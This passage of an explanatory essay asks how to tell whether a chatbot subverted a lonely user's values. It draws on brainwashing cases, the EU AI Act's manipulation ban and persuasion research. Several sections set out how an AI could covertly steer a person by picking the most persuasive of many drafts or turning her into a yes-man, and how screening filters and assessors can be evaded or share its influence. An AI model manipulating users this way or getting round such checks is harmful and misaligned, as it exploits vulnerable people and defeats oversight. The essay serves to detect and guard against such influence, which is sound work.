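It is also unclear who knew that Mara was vulnerable. Her messages about loneliness were in the chatbot's input, but perhaps no employee read them. A court would have to decide whether the company should have known, and the statute's examples of influencers, such as relatives and lawyers, give little guidance.

Her case would be easier than most in one respect, because the conversations are on record and a judge could read what the chatbot wrote to her the night before she made the gift.

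### Experts on brainwashing

American courts have also heard claims that persuasion had replaced someone's whole outlook, which is closer to what Mara's brother suspects. The idea of brainwashing came from attempts to explain why some American prisoners in the Korean War seemed to adopt their captors' beliefs. In 1961, Robert Lifton and Edgar Schein published the main scholarly studies of what Schein called coercive persuasion. Schein thought it could occur wherever physical, social or psychological forces kept someone from leaving, so other experts later applied the theory to religious groups that did not physically confine their members.

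In the most famous case, a small revolutionary group called the Symbionese Liberation Army kidnapped the 19-year-old heiress Patricia Hearst in February 1974 and kept her in a closet. Two months later she helped the group rob a bank, then spent more than a year on the run, passing up several chances to escape. At her trial in 1976, defence psychiatrists testified that she had complied to survive, while prosecution psychiatrists described her as a rebel who had found a cause. The jury convicted her, and she received a seven-year sentence, according to *Patty Hearst Trial*.

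The defence also wanted the psychologist Margaret Singer to testify that, judging by their style, Hearst couldn't have composed some of the statements she wrote or recorded while with the group. In *United States v. Hearst* (1976), Judge Oliver Carter refused to allow this, reasoning that such analysis was too new and that jurors might trust it too much because it sounded scientific. He added that even if someone else had composed the words, Hearst could still have meant them, since people often get help from better writers. Mara could likewise have meant what she said in the letters her chatbot helped her write.

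Defenders of the expert witnesses don't accept that the verdict discredited them. Louis West, who testified for Hearst, complained in The New York Review of Books that the jury never saw the 136-page report he had written with Singer or heard his recorded interviews with Hearst. Arens (1983), in *Psychiatric Credibility in the Patricia Hearst Case*, blames the verdict on a conflict between the two defences Hearst's lawyers used, which were duress for the robbery and psychological coercion for the rest of her conduct.

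### Parents who wanted their children back

In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), the California Court of Appeal considered the case of five adults who had joined Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. Their parents had asked for temporary legal control over them, called conservatorship, in order to have them "deprogrammed".

The parents' evidence resembled what Mara's brother might offer. One father testified that his 25-year-old daughter had once been curious about all kinds of ideas but was now childlike, artificially cheerful and interested in almost nothing except the church. He said even her voice had become higher. A psychiatrist who had spent about an hour and a quarter with each convert reported wide eyes, fixed smiles, poor concentration and a limited vocabulary. A psychologist said the converts' drawings resembled those of prisoners of war subjected to coercive persuasion. She acknowledged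 that her findings matched no category in the standard diagnostic manual.

The converts testified that they had chosen their way of life and that nobody had physically restrained them. One had left the group, thought about it for four days, and gone back. A psychiatrist on their side said the experiences in question usually accompany religious devotion, and a psychologist gave them three tests and found nothing wrong. The trial judge still granted the conservatorships, saying that he could see a parent's love for a child and "I don't even have to go beyond that".

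The appeal judges set aside the orders for the two converts who were still contesting them. They thought reasonable people could disagree about coercive persuasion, and conceded that the parents' expert testimony, if believed, supported the trial judge's conclusion. Their objections were mainly legal. The statute allowed a conservatorship for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". The judges thought this wording might be meaningful when a person had lost property, because a court can measure that loss, but found it "too vague to be applied in the world of ideas". A court would also have to investigate whether the converts' faith was valid before it could decide whether faith or coercion had changed them.

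The converts were not gravely disabled either, since they could feed, clothe and house themselves. The judges held that if brainwashing had left someone in need of treatment, the state had to follow the procedures and safeguards of mental health law, and that anything less would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".

By then, the other three converts had dropped their challenge while in their parents' custody. Lawyers for one of them told the court they couldn't establish whether she had done so freely. Deprogrammers typically confined people in an isolated place, told them they couldn't leave, and attacked the group's beliefs, often with methods like those they accused the group of using. Some families without a court order had their relatives abducted.

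A former church member told the trial court that counselling during a conservatorship had helped him see how the church deceived people. Two other people who had been through deprogramming testified on the converts' side. Gratitude after forced treatment is weak evidence that the treatment was right, just as a convert's contentment is weak evidence that the church recruited fairly. Forcible deprogramming took away people's liberty and made it harder to find out what they believed, because a professed change of mind after weeks of confinement and argument could be a recovery, a second conversion or a way to get released.

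### What the psychologists rejected

Singer later chaired a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion for the American Psychological Association (APA). According to Thomas (1986), in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, most members of the responsible board thought the task force's report was good, although some had mixed feelings about its narrow scope. But in May 1987, after four reviews, the board declined to accept it. The APA's *Memorandum* (1987) attributes the decision to the report's lack of scientific rigour and of an "evenhanded critical approach".

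One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing. The other, Jeffrey Fisher, objected that the report relied on flawed research and anecdotes from people who had chosen to come forward. For example, the report gave no data to support its statement that a significant percentage of cult members suffered harm. Fisher also noted that the dependency it described could be found in psychotherapy and some families.

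In *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000) reply that critics of the theory have exaggerated this decision. They are right about the text of the memorandum, in which the board rejected one report and said it lacked enough information to take a position on the issue. But that doesn't mean the theory had good evidence behind it, and Fisher's review suggests that nobody had yet collected any.

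A court then excluded the theory in *United States v. Fishman* (1990). The defendant, accused of defrauding courts through shareholder lawsuits, pleaded insanity and blamed it partly on influence by the Church of Scientology. He wanted Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe to testify about thought reform. The legal test was whether experts in the field generally accepted their theory. Both sides submitted about the same number of statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists, and the judge, Lowell Jensen, gave more weight to the lack of support from professional associations. He still allowed Singer to testify about the defendant's mental condition without using the theory.

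The ruling is about what a jury may hear, so it doesn't prove that persuasion without force can never overpower anyone. It does explain why it is hard to establish that someone was overpowered this way. Nobody can observe free will directly, so researchers infer coercion from how little people's responses vary. Almost everyone gives money to a mugger with a knife, while responses to a harmless beggar vary. Singer and Ofshe claimed they could identify how much non-physical pressure would overcome a person with a particular personality, but experts had no agreed way to measure that.

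By this standard, a chatbot that changes some users and not others looks like the beggar. But the standard is poor at detecting influence that works only on unusually suggestible people, the kind Singer thought had affected the defendant. If Mara was lonely enough to be one of those people, most users' resistance to the same messages would be weak evidence of whether the chatbot changed her.

Fraud has proved a more workable basis for a claim. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the California Supreme Court distinguished the case from *Katz* and let former members of the Unification Church sue over the deception that had drawn them into coercive persuasion without their knowledge. Their fraud claim didn't require anyone to judge the church's beliefs. Claims that brainwashing alone had held someone captive still failed without physical restraint. The Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not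 Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules* reports one such failure, in a case where a jury had originally awarded $32.5 million. Mara's brother would likewise do better to complain that the chatbot misdescribed the forest than that it took over her mind.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, whose opening words appear in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, prohibits selling or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm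 to that person or others.

The European Commission published guidelines on the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI in February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, so a company can't escape it by showing that its system picked up the techniques in training. The law firm Freshfields adds that it can be enough for an effect on behaviour to be likely, judged objectively from the circumstances. There must also be a plausible causal link between the distorted behaviour and the harm, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

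Mara's £20,000 gift could fall under Article 5(1)(a) if the chatbot used deceptive techniques to obtain it, because her decision to give cost her most of her savings. A regulator would still have to show that calling the forest "scrub" was a technique rather than an error, and that she wouldn't have given the money anyway. Without the gift or another harmful decision, the rule wouldn't apply, even if the chatbot had completely subverted her values. It could, however, protect someone whose values never changed if an AI tricked them into a ruinous investment.

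The EU amended the Act in July 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes two new bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendments withdrew nothing already in force, so the ban on manipulative techniques still stands. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

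National authorities enforce most of the bans, while the Commission's AI Office supervises some systems built on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to investigate and fine the providers of those models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of large-scale harm from manipulation. By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have announced a decision or fine under Article 5(1)(a), so it remains unclear what evidence would convince a regulator that a person would otherwise have decided differently.

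## When the AI or the assessor cannot be trusted

A regulator might read every message the chatbot sent Mara and find each one accurate, polite and relevant. That would do much to clear a chatbot that was simply answering her questions, but much less to clear one that was secretly trying to change her, because it could influence her through its choice of which ordinary messages to send. The people her brother asks for help may also have been influenced in the same way, by the chatbot itself or by friends who use it.

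### Choosing among ordinary replies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested a simple form of selection. They trained a second AI model to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The chatbots were already instructed to persuade, so the experiment measured the additional effect of selection. Selection added 2.32 percentage points to the average shift in political attitudes with open-source models, but only about 0.63 points with the leading commercial models of the time, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

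Selection had some detectable effects. The open-source models made about one more factual claim per conversation. Across the experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate, so checking the chatbot's facts is worthwhile.

Suppose a chatbot's unselected replies push Mara towards the housing plan as often as away from it, and the pushes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The most pro-housing of 12 drafts would push her towards the plan by 1.63 units on average. About one unselected reply in 19 would push her at least that far towards it, so one such reply is unremarkable. But ten unselected replies in a row would average 1.63 units or more only about once in eight million tries.

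### Dai and Christiano on screening messages

In April 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, about a future in which people lose control while AI systems make everything look good to them. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone in that future would avoid AI-powered persuasion. Christiano replied that automated systems would usually examine a message first and tell the recipient what effect it was meant to have.

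Dai doubted this could work. An attacker might tell an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano believed some ideology and began spreading it to friends. Dai asked how the screening system would distinguish that from an ordinary conversation about morality.

Dai suggested, as one possible answer, that Christiano's AI could model what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say and flag anything unlikely as a sign that someone had compromised Dai. Such a filter on a friend's phone would probably flag Mara's first message in favour of the housing plan, which came after ten years of messages about owls.

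Dai then objected that people also change their minds honestly, so the filter would have to predict honest changes too. If someone reached an unexpected conclusion alone, their own AI might warn them that a friend's filter would treat it as suspicious and could block them for mentioning it. Moral progress would then depend on which changes the filters predicted. If the filters were wrong, people might never be able to correct them together, because nobody could tell a sincere proposal for a better filter from one that was part of an attack.

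Christiano suggested examining a message's effects without trying to work out whether its sender was compromised. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. This is clearest when an attacker generates many messages and picks the one most likely to work, because an equally skilled defender would predict the same effects. The defender could then block the message, or explain the mistake it was likely to cause.

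Dai replied that the most worrying attack would look like a normal discussion of what people ought to do. It might include a false philosophical claim that neither Christiano nor his AI could detect. To detect it, they would need to know which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy, and nobody has worked that out.

Christiano's argument is strong on predicting what a message will do, but Dai's objection is about whether the effect is bad. Even if Mara's brother could predict that a point about rents would change her mind, he would still have to judge whether it should. He also has no equally skilled defender to help him, and the system best able to predict Mara's reactions is probably the chatbot he suspects.

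### An estimate that an attacker can't push

Christiano also gave an argument about a defender who is as well informed as the attacker. Let *X* be the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation, *X*′ the judgement she actually reaches, and *X*″ her AI's best guess at *X* after seeing *X*′. An attacker sends her a message, *M*, to distort *X*′, hoping that *X*″ will change too.

Christiano concluded that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, *M* can't push *X*″ in any direction the attacker can predict. He also concluded that if *M* pushes *X*′ in a predictable direction, the AI knows that *X*′ has become less informative about *X*.

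The first conclusion follows from a rule of probability, that the average of someone's future best estimates must equal their present best estimate:

E[*X*″] = E[*X*]

The message can't change *X*, which is what she would conclude under ideal conditions, so it can't change the expected value of *X*″ either.

Suppose Mara's AI thinks ideal deliberation would lead her to rate the housing plan either 4 or 8 out of 10, with equal probability, so its best guess is 6. If the attacker's message adds 2 to whatever she would have said, she says 6 or 10, and the AI subtracts 2 to recover the right answer. If a stronger message makes her say 10 in both cases, her answer gives the AI no information, so its guess stays at 6. Either way, the attacker can't raise the guess on average. The example shows that Christiano's second conclusion is slightly too strong, because the AI can correct for a shift of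 known size without losing any information.

The argument protects the AI's estimate but not Mara, whose judgement is still distorted. Christiano also acknowledged other complications, for example that nobody can define ideal deliberation and that the attacker may know things about other people that the defender doesn't.

That last gap matters when an attacker drafts several natural remarks and always sends the one that raises the person's estimate of *X* the most. At first, the defender can't tell whether a remark is a coincidence or an attack. Christiano argued that after a few of them, the defender would notice that the errors were all in the same direction. In the example with 12 drafts, ten replies would be more than enough to notice this.

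But that calculation assumed that unselected replies push equally in both directions. If the case for the housing is strong, an honest chatbot's replies might also push Mara towards it by 1.63 units on average, and the two conversations could look the same. The attacker can tell them apart because it has seen the 11 drafts it rejected for each reply, but the defender has seen only the replies Mara received. Christiano recognised this limit but thought it arose only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the defender doesn't, or when the defender has chosen to rely on other people's deliberation for safety. Mara's brother is normally in that situation because he is no expert on planning.

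The company could help by keeping the rejected drafts and any scores it used to rank them, and showing them to an independent auditor. Seeing the system's instructions would help too, because its outputs alone may not show what caused a bias. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, recreated a feature on the social network X in which the chatbot Grok explains people's posts. They found that its explanations supported posts against abortion more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. According to *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), the team removed X's instructions one by one and traced the imbalance to a line telling Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary".

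### Looking for the effort behind a change

In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Stuart Armstrong suggests looking for optimisation power. An AI needs a lot of it to make a person hold one particular value, and a small change in the AI's own aims should then lead it to steer the person towards a different one. Armstrong therefore proposes that a process is honest if the person's final values don't depend sensitively on the AI's initial values, and open to manipulation if they do.

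Suppose an AI is meant to satisfy Mara's preferences but can also change them. It gets 8 points if she wants the housing and 5 if she wants to save the forest, so it makes her want the housing. If its designers then double the points for the forest to 10, it makes her want to save the forest instead. Doubling the points would not change the behavior of an AI that had no influence over Mara, because it would serve whichever preference she already had.

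Researchers could try this with groups of people by giving each group a version of a chatbot with slightly different aims, then comparing the users' values afterward. Nobody can do this for Mara's past eight months, because she used only one version.

Armstrong also found a serious flaw in the idea. The AI might turn a person into a yes-man who agrees with whatever it suggests. A yes-man would be useful for almost any aim, so altering the AI's aims wouldn't expose the manipulation. An assessor should therefore look at how far Mara defers to the chatbot as well as how she ranks housing and forests. If she has reversed her opinions whenever the chatbot reversed its own, her present support for the housing is weak evidence of what she values.

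*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) formalizes the problem for AI systems that learn what people want while acting on it. A learning process is "riggable" if the AI's actions can change what it learns on average. An unriggable process is similar to Christiano's *X*″, which nobody can push in a predictable direction, but the paper shows that being unriggable isn't always enough. Suppose Mara is equally likely to want the forest or the housing, and the AI can arrange to record the opposite of whatever she wants. If it does, it still records "forest" half the time on average, but it is wrong every time.

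A stronger condition, which the paper calls "uninfluenceable", rules this out. But a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so to meet the condition its designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. This is a serious drawback for people who expect to keep revising what they want.

### Assessors under the same influence

These defences all assume that the assessor's judgement is sound. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*. They use "drift" to mean a gradual and often unnoticed move away from a baseline, towards a state that someone wouldn't normally reach alone. A person who gets used to checking less of what an AI writes may carry that habit into conversations with family and friends. The family and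 friends' idea of what counts as good evidence could then shift too, even if they never use AI. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues stress that drift isn't always harmful, since it can include learning. They present a framework without new data and call for studies that follow people over time.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines unscripted speech in more than 800,000 podcast episodes. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve", a word early ChatGPT models used often, rose to about 44% above its expected level in the second year after ChatGPT's release, then fell below the expected level. In an experiment with 496 people, a chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", during a picture game. When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word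 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Although the study measured word choice rather than values, it shows that an AI's habits can enter speech that no AI helped to produce.

Chatbots can also affect how people treat each other. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot. Those whose chatbot always agreed with them used more agreeable language with their human partner afterwards. If Mara's friends prepare for awkward conversations with such a chatbot, they may be less likely to tell her she has changed.

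Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled how such effects could spread. They first had models from five families rewrite people's posts on contested topics, and found that the models shifted opinions in largely similar directions, despite instructions to preserve the meaning. In their mathematical model, people repeatedly average their original opinion with their neighbours' opinions, as an AI presents them. If everyone starts with the same opinion, *x*₀, on a scale from 0 to 1, they settle at the value of *x* that satisfies

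*x* = λ*x*₀ + (1 − λ)(*mx* + (1 − *m*)ν)

Here λ is how stubborn people are, ν is the opinion the AI pulls towards, and 1 − *m* is how hard it pulls. With illustrative values of *x*₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.2, *m* = 0.9 and ν = 1, the AI's edit moves a post only from 0.5 to 0.55, but people's opinions settle at 0.64. The total shift is almost three times the first edit because people keep responding to opinions that have already moved. Mara's brother could therefore be affected just by reading other people's posts, although this is a model's prediction and not an observed change.

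Shared wording can make people seem more alike than they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared entries in programming contests and found that the code had become more alike in wording but not in its approach to the problem. Two friends who both call a forest "the site" may still have formed their own views of a plan to build houses there.

### How much agreement is worth

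Suppose five assessors each reach the right conclusion about Mara 80% of the time, and all five say that nobody subverted her values. If their mistakes are independent, each opinion multiplies the odds in favour of that conclusion by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Together they multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared influence makes all five say "no subversion" whatever the truth is, and that otherwise they judge independently as before. They will all say it in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵ = 39.5% of cases without subversion and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ = 10.0% of cases with it. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by only 3.9, about as much as one independent assessor would. Twenty such assessors would be worth even less if they all agreed, because 20 independent people would rarely be unanimous and the shared influence would be the likelier explanation. Their agreement would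 multiply the odds by only 1.1. (All these figures are illustrative.)

For AI judges, researchers have measured how strongly mistakes go together. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry roughly as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models which of two answers was better. Ten judgements, from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4.

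*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models were worth about two independent judges on questions about what a sentence implies. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, rather than the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, so their errors also overlapped, but less than the models' did.

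None of these tasks involved detecting changed values, so the exact figures don't apply to Mara. But her brother shouldn't count a second chatbot's answer as an independent opinion. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give very similar answers even to open-ended questions, and Shen and colleagues found that models asked to predict changes of belief had consistent biases. He may also be biased in the other direction if he has spent months reading alarming stories about AI.

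### Safeguards and what they cost

The most useful protection is a baseline recorded early and then sealed. Mara could have answered a values questionnaire on several days, written a page about the forest, and described what kinds of persuasion she would consider fair. A solicitor or a trusted friend could have dated the papers and kept them sealed. Nobody could then revise them to suit a later story, and Mara couldn't reread her answers before an assessor asked her to recall them. It is too late to do this for the past eight months, but she could still do it for the coming year.

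Preparing this document takes time and foresight, and Mara must entrust private material to someone else. The document may also record values that an AI has already influenced through other people. Her family might treat it as the real Mara and see every departure from it as damage. She should therefore decide in advance who may open it and for what purpose.

It takes less work to hide the order of Mara's letters from the people who rate them. Someone removes the dates and shuffles the letters, and a rater scores how much concern for nature each one shows. A rater who doesn't know which letters came first can't easily fit them into a story of decline. If the rater scores every letter two points too low, the difference between the early and late letters stays the same. But if the rater finds AI-polished writing more sincere and only the late letters are polished, that preference will distort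 the comparison. Removing dates can also hide context, such as a storm that had just damaged the forest, and the polish may show which letters are recent. Someone else will still need the dates to judge what caused any change.

Her brother could also look for assessors whose exposure to AI differs from his own and from one another's. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small models to a group of six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three of the leading models alone, so more independence doesn't guarantee more accuracy. Similarly, someone who has never used a chatbot may see things other assessors miss, but may also mistake a chatbot's routine politeness for flattery.

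Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers to find the mistakes they share. Mara's assessors could practise on conversations from experiments that measured people's attitudes before and after, but no comparable set exists for lasting changes in values.

Anyone using several safeguards must also decide how many alarms justify an accusation. Suppose each of three independent checks raises an alarm in 70% of real cases and 10% of innocent ones (again, invented figures). If her brother acts on any alarm, he will catch 97% of real cases but wrongly accuse the chatbot in 27% of innocent ones. If he waits for all three, false accusations fall to 0.1%, but he will catch only 34% of real cases. If the checks tend to make the same mistakes, requiring all three will prevent fewer false accusations than these figures suggest.

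A single alarm might justify asking Mara more questions, but trying to take control of her money would require far more evidence. Even a mild accusation does harm if it is wrong, because Mara would hear that a conclusion she had reached through months of thought wasn't really hers. She might stop telling her brother what she thinks and discuss her doubts with the chatbot instead.
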